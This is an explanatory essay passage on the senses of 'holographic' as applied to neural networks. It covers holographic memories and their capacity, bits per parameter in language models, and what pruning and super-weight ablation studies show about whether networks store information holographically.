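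The most concrete support for the holographic principle is a duality that Juan Maldacena proposed in the late 1990s. In certain curved universes, a quantum theory without gravity on the boundary completely defines what happens in the interior, where there is gravity. Bousso notes that these universes form a narrow class of limited physical relevance.

### Why the entropy bound doesn't limit networks

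One square centimetre is about 3.86 × 10⁶⁵ Planck units of area. A quarter of that is 9.65 × 10⁶⁴, and dividing by 0.693 gives about 1.4 × 10⁶⁵ bits. This agrees with Bousso's figure of 1.4 × 10⁶⁹ bits per square metre.

A language model with a trillion weights of 16 bits each contains 1.6 × 10¹³ bits, which is below the limit for one square centimetre by a factor of about 10⁵². Only a black hole reaches the limit, and one with a surface of 1 cm² would have about a third of the Earth's mass. Ordinary matter holds far less information. On Bousso's rough estimate, even a ball of radiation this size, as hot as it can get without collapsing into a black hole, would fall short of the limit by a factor of about 10¹⁵.

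A network first runs into limits that don't depend on the computer's surface area, such as the number and precision of its weights, how sparse its features are, and how much cross-talk a readout can tolerate.

Under the holographic principle, a surface is enough to describe a region because the region has no more states than the surface can encode, so the principle isn't a method of compression either. Feature superposition does compress, and it loses accuracy on rare combinations of features.

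Some papers do connect neural networks with Maldacena's duality, but they use the network as a tool. In 2018, Koji Hashimoto and colleagues built a network whose layers represented different depths in the interior and whose weights represented the shape of space there. They trained it on data about the boundary, and the trained weights gave them a geometry for the interior. They were solving a problem in gravity, and their result doesn't imply that a language model, or any other network trained for a different purpose, stores information holographically.

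### Telling which meaning an author intends

| | Optical hologram | Holographic memory | Holographic principle |
|---|---|---|---|
| What it stores or describes | The amplitude and phase of light from a scene | Pairs of patterns, each made of a cue and an item | The complete physical state of a region of space |
| Where | In fringes on a film or in a crystal | In one vector or matrix that all the pairs share | On a surface associated with the region |
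| What a part contains | Usually the whole scene, less sharp and from fewer viewpoints | A noisier trace of many or all of the pairs | No general rule; in Maldacena's duality, a part of the boundary describes only part of the interior |
| What limits the capacity | The wavelength, the grain of the film and its size | Cross-talk, which grows with the number of pairs | Gravity, at about 1.4 × 10⁶⁵ bits per square centimetre |
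| Typical words | Laser, reference beam, fringes, diffraction, wavefront | Cue, key, binding, unbinding, convolution, clean-up | Horizon, boundary and bulk, Planck area, duality, AdS/CFT |

"Bulk" means the interior of the region, and "AdS/CFT" is the usual name for Maldacena's duality. "Clean-up" means comparing a noisy recalled vector with a list of known vectors and picking the closest.

If the text has none of these words, the works it cites may show which meaning is intended. The title *Holograms and Standard Models* (2026) is ambiguous, but the paper's reference list opens with a paper on the cosmological constant, followed by 't Hooft and Susskind, which points to the holographic principle. A reference to Plate or Longuet-Higgins would point to memory models.

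Authors sometimes use "holographic" to mean only that many neurons together represent something. "Distributed" would be a better word for this, since it doesn't imply that a cue can retrieve separate items or that a small part contains the whole.

Texts are hardest to judge when they use two meanings of "hologram" in one argument, as in this invented example: "Like a hologram, a language model encodes its knowledge on a lower-dimensional surface, so every neuron contains the whole." The first half resembles the holographic principle, and the second half resembles the popular saying that every piece of a holographic film contains the whole image. The second half doesn't follow from the first, because the principle is about the surface as a whole and doesn't imply that each small patch contains a blurred copy of the interior.

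"Lower-dimensional" also has different meanings. In the holographic principle, it refers to the two-dimensional surface around a three-dimensional region of space. In a network, it usually means that a layer has fewer numbers than there are features to represent, and those numbers don't form a surface around anything.

Even the optical meaning doesn't support the claim about single neurons. A piece of film shows the scene because it contains many fringes, and their spacing and direction determine where the light goes. A single grain of the film has only one brightness, which isn't enough to reconstruct any part of the picture.

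## Calculating what a holographic memory can store

Cross-talk between stored pairs limits the capacity of a holographic memory, just as cross-talk between features limits how many a layer can represent. Capacity is easiest to calculate for a memory that uses a matrix, where the calculation needs only dot products.

### Adding pairs into one matrix

Suppose we want to store pairs of vectors so that the first vector of a pair, the *key*, retrieves the second, the *value*. The *outer product* of a value v and a key k, written vkᵀ, is a table that contains every number in v multiplied by every number in k. The memory is the sum of these tables, M = Σ vᵢkᵢᵀ. To retrieve a value, we multiply the matrix by its key:

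Mkⱼ = (kⱼ·kⱼ)vⱼ + Σ (kᵢ·kⱼ)vᵢ,

where the sum runs over all the other pairs. If the keys have length 1, the first term is exactly the right value and the sum is noise.

For example, let the key (1, 0) have the value (0.6, 0.8), and the key (0, 1) the value (−0.8, 0.6). The two outer products add up to a matrix with the rows (0.6, −0.8) and (0.8, 0.6). Multiplying it by (1, 0) gives the correct value, (0.6, 0.8). If we add a third pair, with the key (0.6, 0.8) and the value (1, 0), the first row becomes (1.2, 0). Multiplying the new matrix by (1, 0) gives (1.2, 0.8), which is the correct value plus 0.6 times the third value, because the first and third keys have an overlap of 0.6.

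Orthogonal keys produce no noise, but a 1,000-dimensional space can contain at most 1,000 of them. Random keys of length 1 typically overlap by about 1/√1,000, or 0.032. With 100 stored pairs, the noise in a retrieved value is the sum of the other 99 values, each multiplied by about 0.032. If the values are also random and of length 1, they are nearly perpendicular, so the noise has a length of about √99 × 0.032, or 0.3. With 1,000 pairs, the noise has a length of about 1, the same as the correct value.

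That would be a disaster if we needed the value itself. Often, though, we only need to know which of the stored values it is, and then we can take the dot product of the result with each of them and pick the highest. The noise is spread over 1,000 dimensions, so very little of it points towards any one wrong value. The right value scores about 1 in every row of this table:

| Pairs stored | Length of the noise | Typical score of a wrong value | How often the right value wins |
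|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.3 | 0.03 | Practically always |
| 1,000 | 1 | 0.04 | Practically always |
| 10,000 | 3.2 | 0.10 | Practically always |
| 100,000 | 10 | 0.32 | About one time in nine |

A matrix with a million numbers can therefore store 10,000 pairs, even though the noise is then three times as long as the signal. More generally, Nichani, Lee and Bietti (2024) proved in *Understanding Factual Recall in Transformers via Associative Memories* that a d × d matrix can store a number of pairs proportional to d², apart from logarithmic factors, if the answer is picked from a fixed list. Storing more than d pairs requires overlapping keys, because at most d keys can be orthogonal.

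The result also requires every key to have a different value. Suppose half of the 10,000 keys share one value. Their contributions to the noise all lie along that value and typically add up to about 2.2 times its length (√5,000 × 0.032). That is more than the signal, so the memory will often return the shared value when a different one is correct. In such cases, the capacity can fall to about d.

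### Plate's holographic reduced representations

A matrix memory stores a pair of 1,000-number vectors as a table of a million numbers, so the pair can't be used as an item in another pair. Representing language requires this kind of nesting, as in "Hunger caused Mark to eat the fish", where one statement is inside another. Smolensky's tensor products can represent such nesting, but they grow exponentially with its depth.

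Plate (1995), in *Holographic Reduced Representations*, avoided the growth by using *circular convolution*, which combines two lists of n numbers into another list of n numbers. It computes the same products as the outer product but adds them up in n groups, along the diagonals of the table. For three numbers, the convolution of c and x is

- t₀ = c₀x₀ + c₂x₁ + c₁x₂
- t₁ = c₁x₀ + c₀x₁ + c₂x₂
- t₂ = c₂x₀ + c₁x₁ + c₀x₂.

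Combining two vectors in this way is called *binding*. Binding the cue (2/3, 2/3, −1/3) to the item (3, 0, 6) gives (6, 0, 3). To *unbind* the item, we reverse the order of all the cue's numbers except the first, which gives (2/3, −1/3, 2/3), and convolve this with (6, 0, 3) to get (3, 0, 6) back.

I chose that cue because it recovers the item exactly. With a random cue, unbinding gives the item plus noise. For vectors with many dimensions, the noise is about as large in magnitude as the item, even if nothing else is in the memory. Several pairs are stored by adding their bound vectors together, and each extra pair adds about as much noise again. Plate therefore needed a clean-up step, which uses a separate memory of all the known items.

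His example represents "Mark ate the fish" as

(eat + agent ⊛ Mark + object ⊛ fish)/√3,

where ⊛ means circular convolution and each word stands for a vector of 512 numbers. Unbinding with "agent" gave a vector whose dot product was 0.62 with Mark, 0.47 with John and 0.41 with Paul, so the clean-up step correctly returned Mark. John and Paul scored so high because Plate had built the vectors for all three men from shared features, such as "person", plus a random vector for each individual.

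The whole sentence also has 512 numbers, so it can be the object of "caused" in the sentence about hunger. Unbinding twice to find out who ate gave 0.27 for Mark and 0.23 for Paul, a narrow margin. Cleaning up the inner sentence before unbinding its agent is safer.

Binding also solves the problem that different combinations of vectors can have the same sum, as with Smolensky's strings. Kleyko and colleagues call this the "superposition catastrophe", yet another use of the word. With binding, Plate's vectors for "John saw the fish" and "The fish saw John" had a dot product of only 0.33, although the two sentences contain the same words.

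### Why Plate called them holographic

Plate chose "holographic" because memories based on convolution are closely related to holographic storage. Binding corresponds to recording a hologram with the reference beam, and unbinding corresponds to viewing it with the same beam. "Reduced" comes from Geoffrey Hinton's proposal to compress the parts of a whole into one vector the same size as each part.

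The lists of numbers in such a memory have phases, although no light or other physical wave is involved. A Fourier transform splits a list into waves of different frequencies, each with a size and a phase. Convolving two lists multiplies the sizes and adds the phases at each frequency. If a cue has a phase of 50° at some frequency and the item has 100°, the bound vector has 150°, and unbinding subtracts the 50° to recover the item's 100°. In the Fourier version of Plate's method, which Frady and colleagues also analysed, each symbol is a list of random phases.

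Unbinding adds some noise by leaving the sizes wrong, unless the cue's sizes are all 1, as in the three-number example. Dividing by the cue's size at each frequency would correct them, but if that size is 0.1, the division makes any other noise at that frequency ten times larger. This is why Plate usually preferred the approximate method.

The formal analogy with optics therefore extends to the addition of phases, but not to anything that depends on physical space. A number's position in the list doesn't correspond to a place on a film, and the memory's capacity doesn't depend on a wavelength.

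### How much one vector can store

Frady and colleagues derived a formula for the accuracy of Plate's method and several related ones. The task was to store a sequence of random symbols, each bound to its position, in one vector and then recall the symbol at a given position. If the vector has length n and stores M symbols, the right symbol scores on average √(n/M) standard deviations higher than a wrong one. The accuracy depends only on √(n/M) and the number of candidate symbols.

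For a vector of 1,000 numbers and 27 candidates (the alphabet and a space), the formula gives an accuracy of about 98% with 50 symbols stored, 85% with 100 and 19% with 1,000. Guessing would give 4%. So the vector has no sharp capacity limit, and a claim that it can store 1,000 symbols could be true even though most of them would be retrieved incorrectly.

Measuring capacity in bits takes the errors into account. Identifying one of 27 possible symbols takes 4.75 bits, and an unreliable answer provides fewer. When the memory stores 100 symbols, its 1,000 numbers provide about 340 bits in total. The maximum is nearly 0.4 bits per number, reached at around 170 stored symbols, when about a third of the answers are wrong. If each symbol can be any of far more than 27 candidates, the maximum rises to about half a bit per number.

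Plate knew that his method stored little. Three pairs drawn from 1,024 items contain just under 60 bits, and he used 512 numbers to store them, or about 0.12 bits per number. His capacity formula implies that, with that many numbers, the chance of any mistake in finding all three pairs is roughly 1 in 1,000. He accepted this inefficiency because his aim was to represent structure, and he recommended a different kind of memory for long, unstructured lists.

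### What this shares with feature superposition

Like other vector symbolic architectures, a holographic memory resembles a layer with feature superposition in that both have nearly orthogonal vectors and cross-talk. The designer of a holographic memory chooses its vectors at random and also chooses the binding operation, whereas a trained network learns its vectors and has to learn any binding operation it uses.

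Random vectors can work as well as learned ones. Frady and colleagues trained a network with 1,000 neurons to find better vectors for random symbols, but it did no better than the formula predicts for random vectors. Real features are correlated, though, and a network can use those correlations, as in the example of the words about the Beatles.

Sparsity also lets a layer represent a huge number of rare features, because a feature adds no cross-talk when it is absent. It doesn't help a holographic memory in this way, because every stored pair adds noise to every recall, even when nobody needs that pair.

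Some authors also use "superposition" for the matrix memory. Nichani and colleagues call their matrix a superposition of outer products, and cite *Toy Models of Superposition* for the term. In this usage, the things added together are associations in the weights, not features in an activation vector, so "the model stores its facts in superposition" could refer to either.

### Attention as a memory of the text

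At least one kind of network contains an outer-product memory by design. Attention takes the dot product of the current token's query, q, with every token's key, and uses the results to weight a third set of vectors, the tokens' values. Standard attention first puts the dot products through a softmax. *Linear attention* leaves the softmax out, so its output is

Σ (kᵢ·q)vᵢ = (Σ vᵢkᵢᵀ)q.

The expression in brackets is the matrix from the beginning of this section. The two sides are equal by algebra, so linear attention is an outer-product memory. Each new token adds one outer product to the matrix, but the matrix stays the same size however long the text becomes.

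For a text of 10,000 tokens and random keys of equal length, each made of 128 numbers, the noise formula gives noise nearly nine times as long as the signal. This is only a rough guide, because the keys in a trained model aren't random and the model can learn to give unimportant tokens short keys or values. But it explains why a fixed matrix can't retrieve every detail of a long text.

Standard attention avoids this limit by storing every key and value separately, but its storage grows with the text. The softmax also suppresses cross-talk. Suppose the query equals one of 1,000 random keys in 1,000 dimensions, and the model multiplies all the dot products by 10 before the softmax. The matching key then gets about 95% of the weight, whereas in linear attention the noise from the other 999 keys would be as large as the signal.

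### Facts in the weights

It is harder to tell whether a trained model stores its knowledge this way, because its weights aren't labelled as keys and values. Nichani and colleagues worked out how a transformer could do it. In their task, the model is given a text in which a subject, such as France, and a relation, such as "capital", are hidden among irrelevant tokens, and it has to give the answer, Paris.

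Two solutions have been constructed for a transformer with one layer. In both, attention picks out only the subject and the relation. In the first solution, the attention weights also store the facts. They map "France" to the sum of all answers about France, and "capital" to the sum of all capitals. When the model adds the two results, Paris scores about 2 because it is in both sums, while Rome and the name of the French president each score about 1.

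In the second solution, attention passes on the sum of the vectors for "France" and "capital", and the neurons after it store the facts. Neurons can store more than a single matrix of the same width because there can be more of them, and because a nonlinear function can raise the overlaps between keys to a power. Squaring an overlap of 0.032 reduces it to 0.001, while the overlap of a key with itself stays at 1.

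Both solutions can store a number of facts nearly proportional to the number of weights. Nichani and colleagues then trained small transformers of many shapes on randomly generated facts and found the largest set that each could learn with at least 99% accuracy. The size of this set also grew in proportion to the number of weights, and a model with fewer neurons could store as many facts if it had more attention weights.

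This agrees with the theory but is weak evidence that the trained models use the constructed solution. Nichani and colleagues also proved, by counting bits, that if each weight has a fixed precision, the number of facts any method can store grows at most roughly in proportion to the number of weights. Any reasonably efficient method would therefore produce the same straight line.

Their analysis of training gives a more specific prediction. They proved that when there are many more subjects than relations, a simplified model with linear attention first learns to use the relation alone. At that stage, asked for the capital of France, it would name the capital of a random country. Small models went through this stage with both linear and standard attention. This supports their account of how such models learn, although one might expect any learner to pick up the relations first, because each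 relation occurs in many more examples than each subject.

Training can fairly easily produce an outer-product memory, since a single step of gradient descent on a suitable loss gives exactly the sum Σ vᵢkᵢᵀ. Nichani and colleagues leave open how far larger models use similar memories. A direct test would be to subtract an outer product thought to store one fact from a trained model's weights, then check whether the model loses that fact and keeps the others. Adding an outer product to give the model a new fact would be weaker evidence, because it would show only that the weights can store a fact in this form, not that training stored the existing facts this way.

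### Bits per parameter

Researchers can also measure how much a trained network stores without knowing how the storage works. Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025), in *How much do language models memorize?*, trained small transformers on sequences of 64 tokens, each drawn at random from a list of 2,048. Each token therefore contains 11 bits, and each sequence 704 bits. Because the sequences have no pattern to learn, a model can only predict the tokens by memorising them.

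If a model gives a token probability p, someone who has the model needs −log₂ p bits to encode the token. Suppose a trained model gives every token in a 64-token sequence a probability of one half. Encoding the sequence then takes 64 bits instead of the 704 needed without the model, so the model has stored the other 640. Morris and colleagues added up the stored bits over all sequences and kept enlarging the training set until the total stopped rising.

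The totals levelled off at an average of 3.51 bits per *parameter* (a trained number such as a weight) with 16-bit precision and 3.83 with 32-bit precision. Doubling the precision increased the storage by only 9%. The largest model in these averages had 6.9 million parameters and stored about 25 million bits, equivalent to 36,000 complete sequences. These are lower bounds, because the models might have stored more with better training.

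In 2024, Allen-Zhu and Li had estimated a lower figure of about 2 bits per parameter for invented facts. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (2026) combines this with the higher figure to give a range of 2 to 4. The result depends heavily on the set-up. *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* (2026) finds about 0.78 bits per parameter for transformers that had to memorise random labels. It also finds that the total grows roughly in proportion to the number of parameters, as the theory of Nichani and colleagues would predict, but many other theories would predict the same.

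*How Much Can a LoRA Adapter Memorize?* (2026) measures how much information adapters store. Adapters are small sets of extra weights trained while the original model stays unchanged. On a model with 1.5 billion parameters, the adapter stored at least 2.00 bits per adapter parameter. On a smaller model, the largest training set gave a reading of zero. The adapter had learned something about the data, but the method counts only reductions in loss below 704 bits per sequence, and no sequence got below that within the training time. A low reading can therefore mean that training stopped too early.

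The matrix with 10,000 random pairs stores about 13 bits per pair, or 0.13 bits for each of its million numbers. Accepting some wrong answers raises this to roughly 0.4 bits. The transformers that Morris and colleagues trained stored about nine times that higher figure per parameter. So even if they contain outer-product memories, training must store information in them far more efficiently than adding up random pairs does.

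These figures don't support the idea that holographic or superposed storage gives a network almost unlimited capacity. A 16-bit parameter can't store more than 16 bits, however the network arranges its information. At 3.6 bits per parameter, a model with 8 billion parameters would store about 3.6 gigabytes. Morris and colleagues mention a model of this size whose training text took up around 7 terabytes, about 2,000 times as much. Text can be compressed, but not by nearly that much.

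The number of almost orthogonal directions grows exponentially with the width, and claims of enormous capacity are sometimes based on this number. But choosing one direction out of 2⁵⁰⁰ conveys only 500 bits, and using many directions at once brings back the cross-talk. Some associative memories can provably distinguish exponentially many patterns, but like standard attention, they keep every pattern separately, so the storage they need grows with the number of patterns.

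## Testing by damage whether a trained network stores information holographically

A figure in bits per parameter doesn't show how a network arranges what it stores. Researchers can learn more about the arrangement by damaging the network, usually by setting some of its weights or activations to zero, and measuring what it can still do. If "holographic" means more than that many numbers are involved, it makes three predictions about such damage:

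1. Removing any small part harms every ability slightly.
2. No small part is indispensable.
3. Any fragment keeps a blurred version of the whole, as a piece of an optical hologram usually does.

### What a random vector can lose

Holographic memories use random vectors, which meet all three predictions and provide numbers to compare a trained network with. Suppose we set a randomly chosen half of the entries in a long random vector to zero. The dot product of the damaged vector with the original equals the damaged vector's squared length, which is about half the original's. If the original has length 1, the damaged vector has length about √0.5, so their cosine similarity is about 0.5/√0.5, or 0.71. In general, if a share p of the entries is left, the similarity is about √p.

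A fragment that keeps 1% of a vector's entries has a similarity of only 0.1 with the original. But in 10,000 dimensions, its similarity with an unrelated random vector is typically about 0.01, so one can still tell which vector it came from.

No single entry matters much in a vector of 1,000 random entries. The largest usually accounts for about 1% of the squared length, and deleting it leaves a cosine similarity of 0.995 with the original vector. But in a vector with 999 entries of 1 and one entry of 100, deleting the large entry lowers the similarity to 0.30.

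A matrix memory is just as robust to damage. Setting a random half of its entries to zero raises the noise relative to the signal as much as doubling the number of stored pairs would. The matrix of a million numbers that stored 10,000 random pairs would still return the right value more than 99% of the time.

These figures assume random deletion. If the entries follow a bell curve and we choose which half to delete by size, the result changes a lot:

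| Half set to zero | Cosine similarity with the original |
|---|---|
| The smallest entries | 0.96 |
| Random entries | 0.71 |
| The largest entries | 0.27 |

If a vector's entries differ greatly in size, deleting the small ones changes it little. A test that deletes only those entries therefore can't show whether a memory is holographic.

### Spread out, redundant, or whole in every part

The word "holographic" merges three claims about storage. One is that a feature is *spread* over many neurons. Another is that the network stores information *redundantly*, so that we can delete a part and recover everything from the rest. The strongest is that *every part contains the whole*, at least in blurred form. In *Generalized Holographic Reduced Representations*, Yeung, Zou and colleagues (2024) partly separate these claims when they explain why vector symbolic architectures are robust. They say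 that holographic vectors distribute information "evenly" and that vectors with many dimensions distribute it redundantly.

The rotated French and dog features show that spreading doesn't imply redundancy. Each is spread equally over both neurons. If we delete the second neuron, the first still equals 0.707 × (French − dog). That is 0 both for a French text that mentions a dog and for a text with neither feature, so the information that distinguished these two texts is lost.

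Spreading each feature over many neurons doesn't necessarily put every feature in every part of a layer. Suppose a layer has 200 neurons, with a French feature spread over the first hundred and a dog feature over the second hundred. Deleting the second hundred removes the dog feature completely and leaves the French feature untouched. The same is true if the storage is redundant, with every neuron in the first hundred holding the French value and every neuron in the second hundred holding the dog value. One neuron from each group is then enough to recover both features, but the first hundred still contain no information about the dog feature.

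Showing that many neurons respond to French therefore tells us very little about what the network would lose if some of them were deleted.

### How pruning chooses what to remove

The usual evidence for holographic storage is that language models keep working after *pruning*, the removal of weights or larger components, normally done so that a model needs fewer resources to run. *Super Weights in LLMs and the Failure of Selective Training* (Subramanian, Akinfaderin and Sehwag, 2026) cites a 2023 result by Jaiswal and colleagues that pretrained transformers can lose 30% to 50% of their weights without retraining.

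But Jaiswal and colleagues removed the smallest weights, and other methods from that period chose more carefully. *A Simple and Effective Pruning Approach for Large Language Models* (Sun et al.) introduced Wanda, which multiplies the size of each weight by the size of its input and removes the weights with the smallest products. Wanda did much better than choosing by size alone. *Outlier Weighed Layerwise Sparsity (OWL)* also varied the share of weights removed from each layer, according to how many outliers the layer had. With 70% of the weights removed, OWL's perplexity was 61 points lower than Wanda's. Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts text, and a model with a perplexity of 6 is about as uncertain as if it were choosing between six equally likely tokens.

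These methods work because they spare the weights that matter most, so their success doesn't test whether a model can lose an arbitrary part without much harm. *Understanding Token Probability Encoding in Output Embeddings* (2024) estimated how important each dimension was to a model's final readout. Removing the least important 30% to 40% did little harm, but removing the most important first made text quality fall sharply from the start.

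Recent studies mostly remove larger components. *Pruning as a Cooperative Game* (2026) compares ways of choosing which of LLaMA-2-7B's 32 layers to delete. With the SLEB method, perplexity on Wikipedia text was 14 after deleting 3 layers, 19 after 6, 27 after 9 and 58 after 12. With Shortened-LLaMA, it rose from 17 to 305 over the same range. SLEB's gradual rise at first is roughly what we would expect if the network stored information holographically. But both methods are designed to find layers the model can do without, and a transformer's design already explains some of the tolerance. Each layer adds its output to the activation vector it receives, so deleting a layer removes one term from a long sum.

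The losses can also be very uneven across tests. *Locality-Aware Redundancy Pruning for LLM Depth Compression* (2026) gives nine test scores for Mistral-Nemo-12B, which has 40 layers, after pruning with an existing method. When the method removed 13 layers instead of 11, one score fell by 14 points and another rose by 5.

*Mixture-of-experts* models divide the neurons in a layer into many groups, called experts, and use only a few experts for each token. *Higher-order pruning of experts in mixture-of-experts language models* (2026) deleted 10% of a model's experts and then 20%, and the average score over eight tests fell only from 49.0 to 48.1. A simpler rule, based on how often the model used each expert, gave 46.6 at 10%. The model can clearly lose some experts with little damage, but the result again depends on choosing well which ones to delete.

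Choosing neurons at random tests the predictions better. *Diffused Redundancy in Pre-trained Representations* (2023) found that in an adversarially trained image-recognition network, a random 10% of a layer's neurons was more than 90% similar to the whole layer. The similarity measure compares which images the two sets of neurons represent similarly. This is good evidence that a fragment can contain a version of the whole, although ordinary training produced much less redundancy.

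*Redundancy, Isotropy, and Intrinsic Dimensionality of Prompt-based Text Embeddings* (2025) shortened the vectors that represent whole texts. Keeping a random set of numbers worked about as well as keeping the first ones, so a number's position didn't matter much. But these findings concern the output of one layer, which can survive damage that would ruin the network if it happened earlier.

### Single weights that a model can't lose

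The clearest evidence against holographic storage comes from deleting a single weight. In *The Super Weight in Large Language Models*, Yu, Wang and colleagues (2024) removed one of Llama-7B's about seven billion weights, and the model stopped producing coherent text. Removing 7,000 other unusually large weights, some of them larger than that one, did much less damage.

| Change to Llama-7B | Average accuracy on seven tasks | Perplexity on Wikipedia text |
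|---|---|---|
| None | 70.1% | 5.67 |
| 7,000 other large weights removed | 69.2% | 6.08 |
| The super weight removed | 35.1% | 1,211 |

Given "Summer is hot. Winter is", the intact model predicted "cold" with 81% probability. Without the super weight, its top prediction was "the", at 9%.

Yu and colleagues listed between one and six super weights in each of nine models from the Llama, Mistral, OLMo and Phi families. All are in the matrices that write the neurons' outputs back into the activation vector, and most are in early layers.

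Subramanian and colleagues repeated the deletions in four of these models and also deleted three super weights from Llama-3-8B. Perplexity rose enormously in all five. In five newer models, they instead removed the two largest weights from the same kind of matrix, with no measurable effect. The newer models may still have critical parts, because a weight's size is a poor guide to its importance.

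Qin, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *The Achilles' Heel of LLMs*, found a critical set of 11 neurons in Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, one of the five unaffected models. They added noise to the model's input, ranked the neurons by how much their activations changed, and switched them off in that order until perplexity had risen at least tenfold. Switching off the 11 neurons raised perplexity on Wikipedia text from 12 to 401. The same search found critical sets of 3 to 45 neurons in all 21 models they tried, which had 0.5 to 72 billion parameters. In the three largest models, switching off up to 1,000 random neurons raised perplexity only gradually.

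The critical neurons can replace one another, though. In Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, switching off all four raised perplexity from 18 to 1.6 million, but switching off any three raised it to at most 25. Qin and colleagues interpret this as cooperation between the neurons. It also looks like redundancy, since any one of the four is enough to prevent the collapse. If so, the redundancy is limited to four neurons instead of being spread through the whole model.

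A mixture-of-experts model can also depend heavily on a few experts. In *Unveiling Super Experts in Mixture-of-Experts Large Language Models*, Su, Li and colleagues (2025) deleted 3 of the 6,144 experts in Qwen3-30B-A3B, and the average score on nine tests fell from 70.2 to 55.0. When they instead deleted the same number of experts at random, the average was 70.4 for experts drawn from the whole model and 70.2 for experts drawn from the same layers as the original three, so neither the number of experts deleted nor their layers explains the damage.

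Not every model is this fragile. Wesel (2025), in *Language models are getting harder to kill*, a company blog post, looked for individual super weights in four mixture-of-experts models and found that only a Qwen3 model lost the ability to write coherently. Its super weights were in the same three experts that Su and colleagues had identified. *Sparse Neuron Ablation Triggers Catastrophic Collapse of the Language Core* (2025) found that removing five neurons was enough to disable LLaVA-1.5-7b, a model that processes images and text, while disabling InstructBLIP, a comparable model, took at least 1,200. The prediction that no small part is indispensable is false for many language models, but it would go too far to claim that language models in general have a single point of failure.

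### Losing one ability and keeping others

Deleting super weights seems to affect nearly everything a model does. Other deletions mainly affect certain abilities, which conflicts with the prediction of holographic storage that any damage slightly harms all abilities.

Mixtral has eight experts in each layer. *Mosaic Pruning* (2025) reports that, after one pruning method was applied, the model scored 14.0 on a test of writing short programs with six experts left per layer, and 1.6 with four. According to *Mosaic Pruning*, this method leaves general-purpose experts to handle every subject. *The Cost of Down-Scaling Language Models* (2023) found that pruning damages a model's recall of facts before it damages its ability to use information given in the text.

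Smaller components can also be specialised. Qin and colleagues report that Kong and colleagues selectively impaired a model's grammar by simultaneously disrupting many neurons that encode sentence structure. Subramanian and colleagues describe a 2025 study by Liu and colleagues that found groups of neurons for particular relations between things, such as the relation "capital" between France and Paris. Knowledge of each relation was spread over many neurons, and some neurons served several relations, so switching off the neurons for one relation could also affect others. This kind of storage lies between a separate place for each ability and a hologram.

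Deleting part of a network can hurt some tasks more than others even if that part wasn't specialised. Without its three super experts, Qwen3-30B-A3B lost 53% of its score on school mathematics problems but only 4% on easy science questions. This gap could arise without any damage specific to mathematics, because the mathematics problems take several steps and small errors accumulate. If damage lowers the chance of getting each step right from 99% to 90%, the chance of solving a ten-step problem falls from 90% to 35%.

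To rule out task difficulty as the only explanation, researchers need two deletions with opposite effects. If removing one part of the network harms French but spares arithmetic, and removing another part harms arithmetic but spares French, a difference in difficulty alone cannot explain both results.

### Lost information or a disturbed network

A defender of holographic storage could object that, besides removing information, deleting a weight can put the network into a state it never encountered in training, where the remaining parts no longer work properly. The information might still be in the other weights, as a hologram's picture is still on the film when the laser is off.

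This objection is quite convincing for super weights, because a single 16-bit weight can't have held all of the model's knowledge of language. The super weight helps produce one enormous activation in an early layer, which persists through the later layers. Sun, Chen and colleagues, in *Massive Activations in Large Language Models*, found that such activations can be 100,000 times larger than others and hardly change with the input. They work like a constant that the rest of the network depends on. Subramanian and colleagues similarly found that the same nine weights in OLMo-1B produced the largest spikes on all 1,000 texts they tried.

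One reason for this dependence is that language models rescale their activation vectors. Qiu argues in *On the Functional Role of Outliers in Large Language Models* that large outliers control how much this rescaling shrinks the other entries. Suppose the network rescales the vector with 999 entries of 1 and one entry of 100 so that its average squared entry is 1. The 999 small entries become about 0.30. If we delete the large entry first, they stay at about 1, so every later calculation gets inputs more than three times as large as usual, even though we didn't damage any of those 999 entries.

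Yu and colleagues tested how much of the damage came from the missing activation. They deleted the super weight but put the large activation back where it first appears. This raised average accuracy from 35.1% to 50.1%, recovering about 42% of the loss, so the deletion must also cause damage in some other way. Another control replaces a deleted activation with its average value instead of zero, which keeps it close to what the network normally encounters.

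A small repair can also show whether the information survived. *Superweight Surgery*, an online forum post, deleted one super weight from OLMo-1B and then trained a correction to a single row of the damaged matrix for 400 steps, using the intact model's predictions as a guide. The deletion raised perplexity from 17 to 2,884, and the repair brought it back down to 25. The correction changed many weights in the row rather than simply restoring the missing one. One row has far too few numbers to contain what a language model knows, so most of that knowledge must have survived in the rest of the network. This was a quick experiment on one model, but the result is hard to explain any other way.

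The damage from removing super weights therefore shows that the network's operation depends on a few numbers, but not that its knowledge is stored in a few places. Other measurements of severe damage have the same problem. After Qin and colleagues switched off the critical neurons, three models with at least 70 billion parameters scored exactly zero on seven tests. One of these tests has four answer options per question, so guessing would score about 25%. A score of zero means that the models had stopped giving usable answers, and it doesn't show what knowledge they still stored. Wesel's Qwen3 model produced nonsense without its super weights, yet it still scored above chance when he compared only the probabilities it gave to the four possible answers.

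The random deletions by Su and colleagues partly answer the objection. If removing any three experts disturbed the network badly, these deletions would have done so too. But they don't show whether removing the critical experts disturbs the network more because those experts store more or because other parts of the network depend on their output.

### A fair test

A fair test of holographic storage needs several features that pruning studies usually lack.

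1. It deletes parts at random, several times over, and compares this with deleting the parts that seem most important. Both deletions should have the same size and, where possible, be in the same layers.
2. It uses several sizes, from a single component to at least half the network. Small deletions test whether any part is indispensable, and large ones test what a fragment contains.
3. It measures several abilities, such as predicting text, recalling facts, arithmetic and translation, and compares each score with what guessing would give.
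4. It doesn't retrain the network, since even a brief repair can hide most of the damage. To find out what a fragment contains, one can train a new readout on its activations, but this is a separate question from what the damaged network can do.
5. It repeats important deletions with average values in place of zeros, to check for damage caused by unfamiliar states.

A single measurement can be misleading. Removing two of OLMo-7B's super weights multiplied its perplexity by about 4,400, but its accuracy on a four-choice science test fell only from 73% to 61%. Su and colleagues found the opposite pattern when they deleted ten of DeepSeek-R1's super experts. Perplexity rose only from 3.3 to 5.2, while the average score on five difficult tests of science, mathematics and programming fell from 76 to 2.

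If a network stores information holographically, deleting a small part of it should do little harm, whether the part is targeted or chosen at random, and larger random deletions should weaken all its abilities together. If a network fails only after targeted deletions, it may still store its knowledge redundantly, but it relies on a few critical parts to use that knowledge. If each of several deletions removes a different ability, the knowledge is at least partly localised.

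Su and colleagues come closest to such a test. They used random and layer-matched deletions, tested many abilities and did not retrain the model. But their random deletions removed only about 0.05% of the experts in Qwen3-30B-A3B, far too few to show whether a fragment contains the whole. To test that, they would have to delete a random half of the experts and see whether the model still had a weaker version of every ability.

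## Rewriting a claim without the borrowed word

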